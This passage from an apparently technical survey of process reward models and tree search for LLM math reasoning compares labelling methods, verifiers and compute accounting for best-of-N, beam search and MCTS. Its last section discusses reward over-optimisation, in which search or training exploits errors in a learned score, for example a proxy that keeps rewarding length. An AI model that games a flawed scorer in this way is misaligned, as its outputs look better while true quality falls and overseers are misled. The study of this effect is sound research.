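where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the soft label of the prefix and $\mathrm{len}(r)$ the rollout's length in tokens. With the published settings of $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$, a wrong 500-token rollout scores 0.83 if 7 of 8 rollouts from its prefix succeeded and 0.49 if only 1 did. The search therefore favours mistakes that the policy should have avoided, much as Lightman's group favoured convincing wrong answers.

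For the same compute, Luo and colleagues got 75 times as many labels from OmegaPRM as from the full method (15 million versus 200,000). Many of the OmegaPRM labels share a prefix, so they are probably less useful than the same number of labels from separate solutions. The group trained on a random tenth of them.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. According to the abstract, Gemini Pro rose from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. But a plain majority vote over 64 solutions gives 67.2%, and weighting that vote with a PRM trained on PRM800K gives 67.6%.

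### How often rollout labels are wrong

A prefix with value $p$ gets a positive hard label with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The soft label has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$.

| True value | Marked correct, 4 rollouts | Marked correct, 8 rollouts | Marked correct, 16 rollouts | Standard error of soft label, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 0.11 |
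| 0.30 | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 0.18 |

With 8 rollouts, a prefix with a 10% chance of success is marked correct 57% of the time, and more rollouts would raise that share. If the label should mean that the prefix is viable, the other 43% of the labels are wrong, and more rollouts would fix them. But if the label should mean that the step is true, and the 10% comes from lucky recoveries after a false step, more rollouts would add to the 57% that are wrong.

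In Tom's shopping problem, the false step "the shirts cost 60 dollars" had a value of 0.40. At least one of 8 rollouts from it would succeed 98% of the time, so the hard label would almost always mark the step correct.

Shao and colleagues saw this effect when they checked hard labels against 160 grade-school steps they had marked by hand. The hard labels' accuracy reached 86% with 4 rollouts, then declined as they added more, which they traced to false positives. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

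However, soft labels are too noisy to measure the progress made by a single step. If a step raises the value from 0.80 to 0.90, the difference between two 8-rollout estimates has a standard error of 0.18, nearly twice the progress. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts from each prefix. Labelling a ten-step solution this way requires generating 450 solution lengths of text.

Noise can also mislead a binary search. If the prefix after step 5 is sound but has a value of only 0.10, there is a 43% chance that all 8 rollouts fail. If they do, the search looks for the error in the first half and never returns to the second.

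### Lucky answers and sound steps

A language model can also label steps directly, as a person would. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared one such judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with rollouts on the same 860,000 solutions. They also trained a PRM on PRM800K, which had about 264,000 examples after they removed overlaps with the test set.

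They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and correct solutions. They also had each PRM choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | F1, GSM8K (grade school) | F1, Omni-MATH (olympiad) | F1, average of four subsets | Accuracy, best of 8 |
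|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data, but they covered different solutions, so only the rollout and judge labels can be compared directly. Rollout labels were best on easy problems and worst on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on them accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 95% for the judge-trained PRM. This would be expected if the completer often fails on hard problems even when the steps so far are correct, because those steps then get negative labels.

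The opposite mistake is to accept a faulty step because the final answer is right. ProcessBench has 259 Omni-MATH solutions that contain a faulty step but reach the right answer. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the faulty step in 1.2% of them, and a PRM trained on PRM800K from the same base model found it in 28.2%.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on rollouts produces a value model, which should not be expected to check correctness. This also explains why the order reverses in the last column, where the PRMs choose among finished solutions. Only the final answer is scored there, so a PRM is not penalized for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. The differences in that column are small, though, and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three PRMs.

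The best way to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution also depends on the source of the labels. The product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The last step's score worked better for rollout-trained PRMs, because each step's score is a value that already accounts for the whole prefix, so multiplying the scores counts the early steps repeatedly.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

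Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so a solution's label is more likely to be right when they agree on it. Suppose a judge gets 15% of yes-or-no labels wrong, rollouts get 25% wrong, and the errors are independent. The two methods then agree on 67.5% of labels, and 5.6% of those are wrong.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of the 860,000. The resulting PRM was much better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge labels. Filtering therefore reduced the training data needed but not the labelling, since both methods had to label every solution first. It also can't remove errors that the two methods share.

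The group applied this filter to a larger collection to train its final 7-billion-parameter PRM. The model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose correct answers 67.6% of the time, finally beating the majority vote. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without PRM training.

Studies disagree about whether hard or soft labels train the better PRM. Shao's group found little difference. Luo's group found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified steps with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and Zheng's group found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They think soft labels penalise correct steps when the rest of the problem is difficult. Luo's group had removed questions that were too hard for its policy before training, which may have kept this penalty small. When rollouts are the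 only source of labels, Zhang and Zheng's group recommends counting a step as wrong only if all 8 rollouts fail. The group also tried stricter thresholds, from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

### Repeated judging and external tools

A judge needs no answer key, and asking it several times makes it more reliable. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, up from 76% for a single check. If the errors had been independent, a vote of 16 checks with 76% accuracy would have been right almost 99% of the time. The judge must therefore repeat many of its mistakes, and more votes won't remove those.

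The PRM trained on these votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on labels from a judge that was shown the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that this judge tended to mark faulty steps as correct when the solution ended correctly and sound steps as wrong when it did not, much as rollouts do. Their method also takes a lot of compute, since checking 64,000 solutions 16 times each requires about a million checks.

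Checking steps with a mathematics program avoids a weakness of judge models, which tend to approve fluent but false statements. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns each step into a query for such a program, Wolfram Alpha in the experiments. If a step claims that $60x - 30(20 - x) = 660$ gives $x = 14$, the program solves the equation and confirms the answer. A step gets +1 if it passes and −1 if it fails.

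These checks take place inside a Monte Carlo tree search. The reward for a rollout averages the checks on its later steps, weighted by distance, and adds $\beta F$, where $F$ is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The value of the current step is this reward plus the step's own check. The sign of that value becomes the training label, so a false step can still get a positive label. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and equal weights, a step that fails its check gets −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 if every later step passes and the final answer is correct. A later filter is meant to remove examples whose explanations contradict their labels.

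Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained on 40,000 labelled samples, a tenth of the data used to train the best earlier PRM with automatic labels. They report a relative improvement of up to 26% on ProcessBench. But they discarded solutions that the program could not verify. A choice of strategy, such as working backwards from the total, is hard to express as a Wolfram Alpha query, so the remaining examples probably contain more calculation and less planning than ordinary solutions.

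### Verifiers that reason before they score

An ordinary PRM reads a solution and outputs a score for each step. A *generative* verifier writes out its reasoning about each step before judging it, and needs far fewer labels because the underlying model can already do much of the mathematics.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a process reward model (PRM) called ThinkPRM. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 of its written checks in which the verdict on every step matched the human label. This used about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning the largest model on these checks took 4.5 hours on one GPU. ThinkPRM beat ordinary PRMs trained on all of PRM800K, which the group counts as 712,000 labels, by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench.

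It also led by 8% on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on programming problems, although it was trained only on mathematics. The physics test had 86 questions, so the 8% lead amounts to about seven answers.

Without fine-tuning, the same models judge erratically. Changing a few words of the instructions moved F1 by as much as 3 to 4 points, and some checks never reached a verdict because the model kept repeating itself or tried to solve the problem. Good step labels also remained important, since 65,000 checks filtered by step labels trained a better verifier than 128,000 filtered only by whether the final verdict matched the answer.

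The drawback is that every score now requires writing. The training checks averaged 1,037 tokens for solutions of 9.5 steps, or about 109 tokens per step, and on hard problems ThinkPRM writes 1,000 to 5,000. Consider a beam search with 16 candidates at each of ten steps, in which the verifier rereads the whole prefix every time. At 109 tokens per step it writes

$$16 \times 109 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) \approx 96{,}000$$

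tokens. If a step is 30 tokens long, the policy itself writes only 4,800. Averaging four checks per score improved beam search by more than 5 points, but it also quadruples this cost.

A generative verifier shifts compute from labelling to running the verifier. At 300 tokens per solution, the *Math-Shepherd* labelling described above takes about 4.8 billion tokens, enough for roughly 50,000 of these beam searches if the models are the same size. A developer who expects to run fewer searches than that would use less compute with the generative verifier, even if scoring with an ordinary PRM took no compute.

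Khalifa and colleagues also mention that the verifier's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes candidates harder to rank, and that after calling one step wrong, the verifier is more likely to reject the next ones.

### Long reasoning and other subjects

Reasoning models often write hundreds of steps and revisit their own mistakes, both of which make labelling harder. At 8 rollouts per step, labelling a 200-step solution requires generating 796 solution lengths of text. Each length is 20 times that of a ten-step solution, so the total is about 440 times as many tokens as in the ten-step example. Binary search would greatly reduce this number, but labels that stop at the first error are poorly suited to solutions that correct themselves. If the policy makes a mistake at step 20 and corrects it at step 25, the correction and everything after it go unlabelled. ReasonFlux-PRM, a model cited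 in *VeriBound* (2026), is designed for long chains of thought and takes the whole trajectory into account.

Other subjects often lack an answer key or a calculator, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* reports PRMs for translation, finance and combinations of text and images. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues) checks each step of a medical argument against retrieved guidelines and other reference material. *SCI-PRM* (2026) covers scientific problems in which the policy uses software tools. Its automatic judge marks each step true or false using a record of the tool call and its output.

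*VersaPRM* (2025) uses written criteria to label steps in several subjects. A good step must be correct, follow from the earlier steps and be easy to verify, but it may lead in a direction that later fails. A step that takes extensive work to check counts as bad, even if it is correct. This rule makes the labels easier to assign, but it could teach a PRM to avoid difficult steps.

Labels can also come from formal verification tools, which check logical statements mechanically. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites 2026 work that trains step verifiers with such tools. It also notes that for agents that act in the world, developers usually have to infer from the eventual outcome whether an action was right, which brings back the problems of rollout labels.

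*PRO-Step* (2026) tested how reliable a judge's labels are outside mathematics. Its policy searches for documents, reasons about them and then answers a question. In a sample of 50 solutions, human markers agreed with the judge, QwQ-32B, on 84% of the steps. The paper also measured the judge's agreement with a stronger language model using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether the reasoning added anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that comparison, so their figure is the least certain.

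## Choosing a search method and counting its cost

A developer collects labels and trains the PRM up front, but the search uses compute on every question. Studies of search methods disagree partly because they count different parts of that compute.

### What to count

The usual measure is the number of tokens the policy generates, since a language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes. The scorer also uses compute, because it has to read a prefix before it can score it. A pass through a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total for one question is roughly

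$$C \approx 2P_{\pi}T + 2P_{r}R$$

where $P_{\pi}$ and $P_r$ are the parameter counts of the policy and the scorer, $T$ is the number of tokens the policy writes, and $R$ is the number the scorer reads. A generative verifier writes tokens of its own as well. Liu and colleagues note that scoring adds more overhead in a guided search than in best-of-N.

Memory limits how many branches a search can keep open. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text each time it writes a new token. Branches that start from the same prefix can share the prefix's part of the cache if the software allows it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends a method called ETS when memory is short. ETS shares the cache between branches and removes redundant ones.

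Waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. A graphics processor with spare capacity can generate 24 solutions at once in little more time than it needs for one. A tree search has to pause after each step while the scorer rates the candidates, and the scorer may have to wait for the longest candidate to finish. On a server already busy with other users' questions, parallel work adds more waiting time, so total compute matters more.

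*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting generated tokens, scorer compute, waiting time, throughput and peak memory separately, and stating whether the software shares prefixes. It warns against comparing methods by the number of finished solutions, because two searches can return the same number after very different amounts of computation.

### One budget spent three ways

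Suppose that a solution has $M = 10$ steps of $\ell = 100$ tokens each, and that the policy may write 24,000 tokens.

Best-of-N writes $N$ complete solutions, so it costs $NM\ell$ tokens and $N$ scorer calls. The budget pays for $N = 24$.

A beam search that keeps $K$ prefixes and samples $b$ continuations of each generates $Kb$ candidates at every step. Over $M$ steps of $\ell$ tokens each, it generates $KbM\ell$ tokens and makes $KbM$ scorer calls. With $K = 4$, $b = 6$, $M = 10$ and $\ell = 100$, and with 24 candidates sampled for the first step, the total is 24,000 tokens and 240 scorer calls.

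The MCTS in this example writes $b$ children of the selected prefix in each iteration, has the PRM score them, runs one rollout from the best child, and scores the finished solution. If the selected prefixes have $\bar d$ steps on average, $I$ iterations cost

$$I\ell\,(b + M - 1 - \bar d)\ \text{tokens and}\ I(b+1)\ \text{scorer calls}$$

With 8 children and an average depth of 2, each iteration takes 1,500 tokens, so the budget pays for 16 iterations.

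| | Best-of-24 | Beam search, 4 × 6 | MCTS, 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the policy writes | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Scorer calls | 24 | 240 | 144 |
| Tokens the scorer reads, without a cache | 24,000 | 132,000 | 54,400 |
| Waits for scores | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| Tokens written one after another | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12,800 |
| Peak tokens in the policy's cache, with sharing | 24,000 | 6,000 | 13,500 |
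| Finished solutions | 24 | 24 | 16 |

The beam search makes ten times as many scorer calls as best-of-24. If the scorer reprocesses the whole prefix on each call, it processes 24 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 132,000 tokens. With a scorer the same size as the policy, the beam search then uses 3.25 times as much compute as best-of-24. If the scorer caches the prefixes, both methods use the same amount of compute.

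MCTS takes the longest because each iteration depends on the results of the one before. It generates 12,800 tokens in sequence, compared with 1,000 for the other two methods. Running several iterations at once would shorten the wait, but the search would choose some branches without the latest results.

The table also shows why iterations and nodes are poor measures of compute. If the PRM's score replaces the rollout, an iteration takes 800 tokens, and the same token budget allows 30 iterations instead of 16. Counting nodes understates the compute MCTS uses relative to beam search, because the MCTS tree holds 128 steps while the beam search writes 240, and the tokens in the rollouts never become nodes.

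*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) cites the Tree of Thoughts experiments on the Game of 24 as evidence that tree search can be nearly four times as efficient as parallel sampling. The underlying graph plots accuracy against nodes visited, so it leaves out the calls in which GPT-4 rated each partial solution.

### What searches have cost

Xiang and colleagues also ran one of the more compute-intensive searches reported. They wanted a written trace of a search, including its dead ends and backtracking, from which a model could learn to search within its own reasoning. They tested this on a mathematics problem that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved in 8 of 128 attempts. To estimate the value of each prefix, they ran 128 rollouts from it and checked them against the known answer.

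A single tree took up to 20 million tokens, about $100 and as much as half an hour, partly because of limits on model use. Later in the same paper, the cost is given as up to hundreds of dollars. In the ten-step example above, 128 rollouts from each of eight first steps would take 921,600 tokens, so 20 million tokens would cover only about 22 such expansions.

The search also kept leaving prefixes with values as high as 1.0 to try others, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the exploration bonus. They then tried a search that needs less computation, loosely modelled on the path-finding algorithm A*. This search always extends the prefix with the highest value and stops at the first correct solution. It backtracked less, but neither search was an efficient way to get an answer, since 16 independent attempts would have produced one correct solution on average.

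In *Inference Scaling Laws*, an early comparison at equal compute, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that MCTS did worse than independent sampling at every budget on MATH500. They attribute this to the compute that rollouts use, but according to their appendix, the PRM supplied the values of new nodes. Their other explanation fits better: MCTS left many solutions unfinished, so fewer were available for the final vote.

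They proposed *reward balanced search* (REBASE), which works through the tree one layer at a time and has no rollouts. At each depth it divides a fixed number of continuations among the prefixes according to their PRM scores. If $B$ continuations are available, prefix $j$ with score $R_j$ receives

$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right)$$

where $T_b$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With $B = 24$ and the published setting of $T_b = 0.1$, four prefixes with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 receive 16, 6, 2 and 0 continuations. When a solution finishes, $B$ falls by one, so the search always ends with the planned number of solutions.

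With Llemma-7B as the policy and a vote weighted by PRM scores, 32 solutions from REBASE gave 46.8% accuracy on MATH500, while 256 independent solutions gave 45.5% and used 6.8 times as much compute. REBASE's advantage came from the harder problems; the methods did about equally well on the two easiest levels of MATH.

These totals appear to leave out the scorer, a 34-billion-parameter PRM, because Wu and colleagues list the same compute for best-of-N as for majority voting, which needs no PRM. If the PRM processed each token once, including it would raise the compute of both methods in the same proportion, and REBASE's advantage would stay at 6.8 times. If it reprocessed the prefix at each of ten steps, the advantage would shrink to about 1.4 times.

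In the more recent *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each policy on four sets of problems in mathematics, programming or logic. The table gives each policy's average accuracy and, in brackets, its token use as a percentage of that for best-of-N. The last column shows their own method, width-limited tree search.

| Policy | Best-of-N | Beam search | MCTS | Width-limited |
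|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% (100) | 56.9% (69) | 56.1% (430) | 62.4% (141) |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7% (100) | 34.4% (125) | 35.0% (281) | 38.4% (84) |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% (100) | 40.7% (132) | 41.2% (317) | 45.7% (82) |

MCTS used 2.2 to 6.3 times as many tokens as beam search and never beat it by more than 0.6 percentage points. The count includes only the policy's tokens, so it omits the extra scoring that all three guided searches require.

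### Budgets spent near the root

The search gains little for the compute it uses, partly because the tree grows exponentially with depth. With 8 children per prefix, a complete ten-step tree has more than a billion leaves. If the search in the worked example spread its 16 iterations evenly, it would expand only the problem itself, all eight first steps and seven of the 64 second steps. It would never choose between candidates for the fourth step or later, so single rollouts would have to supply the rest of each solution.

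Width-limited tree search prevents this by capping the number of prefixes at each depth. Once a layer is full, the search can extend only prefixes in that layer or deeper. It can still backtrack within those layers, but new work has to move towards the end of the solution. With a cap of 4 and ten steps, the tree has at most 40 nodes plus the finished solutions. An optional rule deletes the relatives of a finished solution, which reopens the upper layers to a different approach.

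A search can also open new branches too late to finish them. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, observe that most tree searches use the budget only to decide when to stop. Their version of MCTS tracks the fraction of the budget that remains,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{budget}}$$

and multiplies the exploration bonus by it. As $\rho$ falls, the search also gives deeper unfinished prefixes a larger bonus and becomes less willing to add children to a prefix that already has some. With 6,000 of 24,000 tokens left, the exploration bonus is a quarter of its original size.

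With Llama-3.1-8B and 30,000 tokens per problem, ordinary MCTS solved 43.0% of the problems in the hardest level of MATH500, compared with 45.0% for repeated sampling. On the 60 AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025, MCTS solved 8.9% and sampling 5.6%, a gap of two problems. The budget-aware version of MCTS reached 10.6% on AIME. Its score on the MATH500 problems rose from 39.3% at 10,000 tokens to 46.5% at 20,000, then fell to 44.3% at 30,000. Miyamoto and colleagues count only the policy's output, not the use of GenPRM-7B, the model that scores the steps. This favours the tree searches, which call the scorer after every step.

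Widening the search can stop helping even in a shallow tree. In *Forest-of-Thought*, Bi, Han and colleagues (2024) increased the number of partial solutions that Tree of Thoughts kept per layer from 2 to 32 on the Game of 24. The gains shrank as the number grew, and the last increase brought no significant improvement.

### Too many visits to one step

More search can lower accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K with Llama2-7B, a model from 2023. At each step, this search runs many simulations and then favours the candidate it visited most often. On problems it got wrong, a few candidates had received most of the visits, and the imbalance grew with the search budget. The search visits a candidate more often if it looks good early, and then favours it because of those visits.

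The proposed fix, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides simulations among candidate next steps. It first adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the candidates' log-probabilities and keeps the $M$ candidates with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing $M$ different candidates at random, favoring the more probable ones. It then applies *Sequential Halving*, which splits the simulations equally across rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round.

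With 24 simulations and 8 candidates, there are three rounds of 8 simulations. Each of the 8 candidates gets one simulation, then each of the remaining 4 gets two, and then each of the last 2 gets four. No candidate can receive more than 7 of the 24. The score that decides which ones survive is

$$g + \log p + (50 + N_{\max})\,v$$

where $g$ is the Gumbel noise, $p$ the candidate's probability, $v$ its estimated value and $N_{\max}$ the largest number of visits to any candidate. After the first round, an advantage of 0.1 in value adds 5.1 to the score, which offsets a probability about 160 times lower. A candidate's own visit count does not add to its score.

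| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

Best-of-32 scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens, so at the largest budget the AlphaZero-style search had lost nearly all its advantage over Best-of-32. On the Game of 24, the AlphaZero-style search's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.9% between the medium and large budgets, while ReSCALE's rose from 83.4% to 85.3%. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing Sequential Halving from ReSCALE lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

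The repair prevents the decline, but it does not make a large budget worthwhile. Going from the medium to the large budget, ReSCALE gained half a point on GSM8K but used more than twice as many tokens. This gain is smaller than the variation Ugadiarov and colleagues found between different settings of the same search.

### Searches that cannot start or cannot continue

*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) recorded why searches stopped as well as how often they were right. It tested two methods with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters as the policies.

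DPTS, a parallel form of MCTS, often ran out of tokens before finishing one solution. With 3,000 tokens, it reached an answer, correct or not, on only 29% of MATH500 problems with the smaller policy and 26% with the larger one. With 10,000, it reached one on about 70%. Mahila and colleagues explain that its value estimates are too noisy to guide the search until it has completed enough rollouts. Wu and colleagues had capped solutions to the same problems at 1,024 tokens, so 3,000 tokens would be enough for nearly three solutions of the maximum length.

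SSDP, the other method, saves tokens by merging similar branches. It turns each new step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges two siblings if their similarity exceeds 0.75. It never explores the discarded sibling's continuations. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, SSDP reached an answer on more than two thirds of MATH500 problems, far more than DPTS. But it used about 2,000 tokens on average whether the budget was 3,000 or 10,000, because it ran out of branches to expand.

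The merging did the most damage with the smaller policy on GSM8K, where 1,308 of 1,319 searches ended because they ran out of branches. Accuracy was about 24%, compared with 57% for the larger policy. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents different ideas with more similar numbers, so the same threshold merges steps that should stay separate. They recommend adjusting the threshold during the search based on progress and the remaining budget, but did not test this.

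### One idea in several wordings

Unlike SSDP, which merges too much, ordinary MCTS treats different wordings of the same approach as separate branches. In Tom's shopping problem, "apply the 10% discount to the shoes first" and "the shoes cost 108 dollars after the coupon" start the same approach, but MCTS counts visits to each separately. After eight visits to the first, the second still gets the large bonus for an unexplored branch.

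Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, prove how much this can waste in a simplified case with a single choice and no tree. Suppose a bad idea appears in $m$ wordings and has an average reward $\Delta$ below that of the best idea. Over a large number $T$ of trials, a search with separate counts tries the bad idea about

$$\frac{2m\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

times. If the wordings share a count, the factor $m$ disappears. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the search spends about 55 trials on a bad idea with a shared count and 221 on the same idea in four wordings with separate counts. A second theorem extends the result to trees. Both describe the limit of very long searches, whereas the searches in the experiments stopped after at most 128 iterations.

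The practical difficulty is recognising when two wordings express the same idea. Zhang and colleagues train a small extra layer on the policy's internal representation of the text. Each time a representation comes up, they pair it with a new list of random +1s and −1s, and the layer learns to predict the list. The layer can learn the list exactly if the representation has come up once, but after $n$ times its best prediction is the average of the $n$ lists. The squared entries of that average have a mean of $1/n$, so the size of the prediction gives an estimate of $n$, called a *pseudo-count*. Similar texts should get similar pseudo-counts because their representations are similar. The search uses pseudo-counts in place of visit counts in its exploration bonus.

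The experiments used five sets of competition problems and let the policy use tools. With the trained policy fixed, replacing ordinary counts with pseudo-counts raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.8% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B. Using pseudo-counts in training as well raised accuracy by 5.0 and 4.4 points over MCTS with ordinary counts throughout. On questions that required looking up documents, changing the counts at inference improved results by only about half a point, because those searches had fewer distinct branches and so less repetition to remove.

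It is less clear that shared counting explains the gains. After 16 training updates on one branch, the pseudo-count rose by 5.5% for a sibling with the same idea and fell by 3.2% for a sibling with a different idea. The direction is right, but a fully shared count would have risen far more. Zhang and colleagues also freeze the extra layer at inference, so the pseudo-count then reflects how familiar an idea was in training and does not change as the current search revisits it. Part of the benefit may come from steering the search towards approaches that were unusual in training.

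### Equal tokens and equal time

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that generating far fewer tokens barely changed the search time, so counting tokens alone would have overstated the efficiency gain. On 60 AIME problems, pseudo-counts reduced the tokens generated by 22% for Qwen3-4B and 42% for Qwen2.5-7B. The time per collected solution fell from 16.7 to 16.0 seconds for the first model and rose from 12.1 to 12.8 seconds for the second. Computing the pseudo-counts took only 5% to 7% of the search time, which explains only a small part of why time did not fall in line with tokens. Even after the reduction, Qwen3-4B generated about a million tokens per problem to collect 16 solutions.

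The best-known case for MCTS with a PRM also depends on how cost is measured. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares the accuracy of four methods on mathematics problems. Measured by generation budget per question, MCTS came first, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority vote. Measured by hours of running time, best-of-N led at first, and MCTS overtook it only when more time was available. The paper concludes that MCTS is best when compute is abundant and that best-of-N is the practical choice when it is not.

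A generation budget counts only what the policy generates, so the first graph leaves out the scorer's work. In the ten-step example, it would not show that beam search makes ten times as many scorer calls as best-of-N, and MCTS six times as many. Chen and colleagues trained PRMs with up to 72 billion parameters. A scorer that large does about ten times as much arithmetic for each token it processes as a 7-billion-parameter policy does for each token it generates.

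Running time includes scoring and waiting, so the second graph is the better guide for someone who needs an answer quickly. But the point at which MCTS overtakes best-of-N depends on the hardware and on how well the software shares prefixes and runs branches in parallel. A faster implementation of the same tree search would move that point earlier, while a larger scorer would move it later. Chen and colleagues' result therefore supports MCTS for a user who can wait, but it does not establish that MCTS gets more accuracy from the same total compute.

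## How search exploits errors in a learned step score

A larger search budget gives the policy more chances to write a good step, but also more chances to write a bad one that the PRM rates too highly. If the search selects these bad steps often enough, extra compute lowers accuracy. *Over-optimisation* means raising a learned score until true success stalls or falls. The most careful measurements of over-optimisation are for whole responses, not individual steps.

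### Over-optimisation of whole responses

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Having people judge the responses at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this *gold* model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised responses against a proxy and used the gold model to check how good the responses really were.

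They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 for 4 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 10 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score over the original policy followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

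$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, and the gain is gone at $d = 4$, or about 24 million samples. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to about 24 million samples. Because best-of-n moves away from the policy slowly as $n$ grows, a modest improvement in the reward model allows far more sampling.

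The group chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 samples, and the curve correctly predicted gold scores for up to 60,000 samples. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the position of the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

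Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A response whose proxy score is $x$ above average then has an expected gold score above average by

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. The gold score can fall only if the proxy becomes less accurate on the unusual responses that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

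All these experiments scored whole responses, and the group left beam search to future work. A step-by-step search selects many times within one solution and discards partial solutions before their outcomes are known.

### Beam search on easy and hard problems

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search performed much better than best-of-N at small budgets but often performed worse at large ones.

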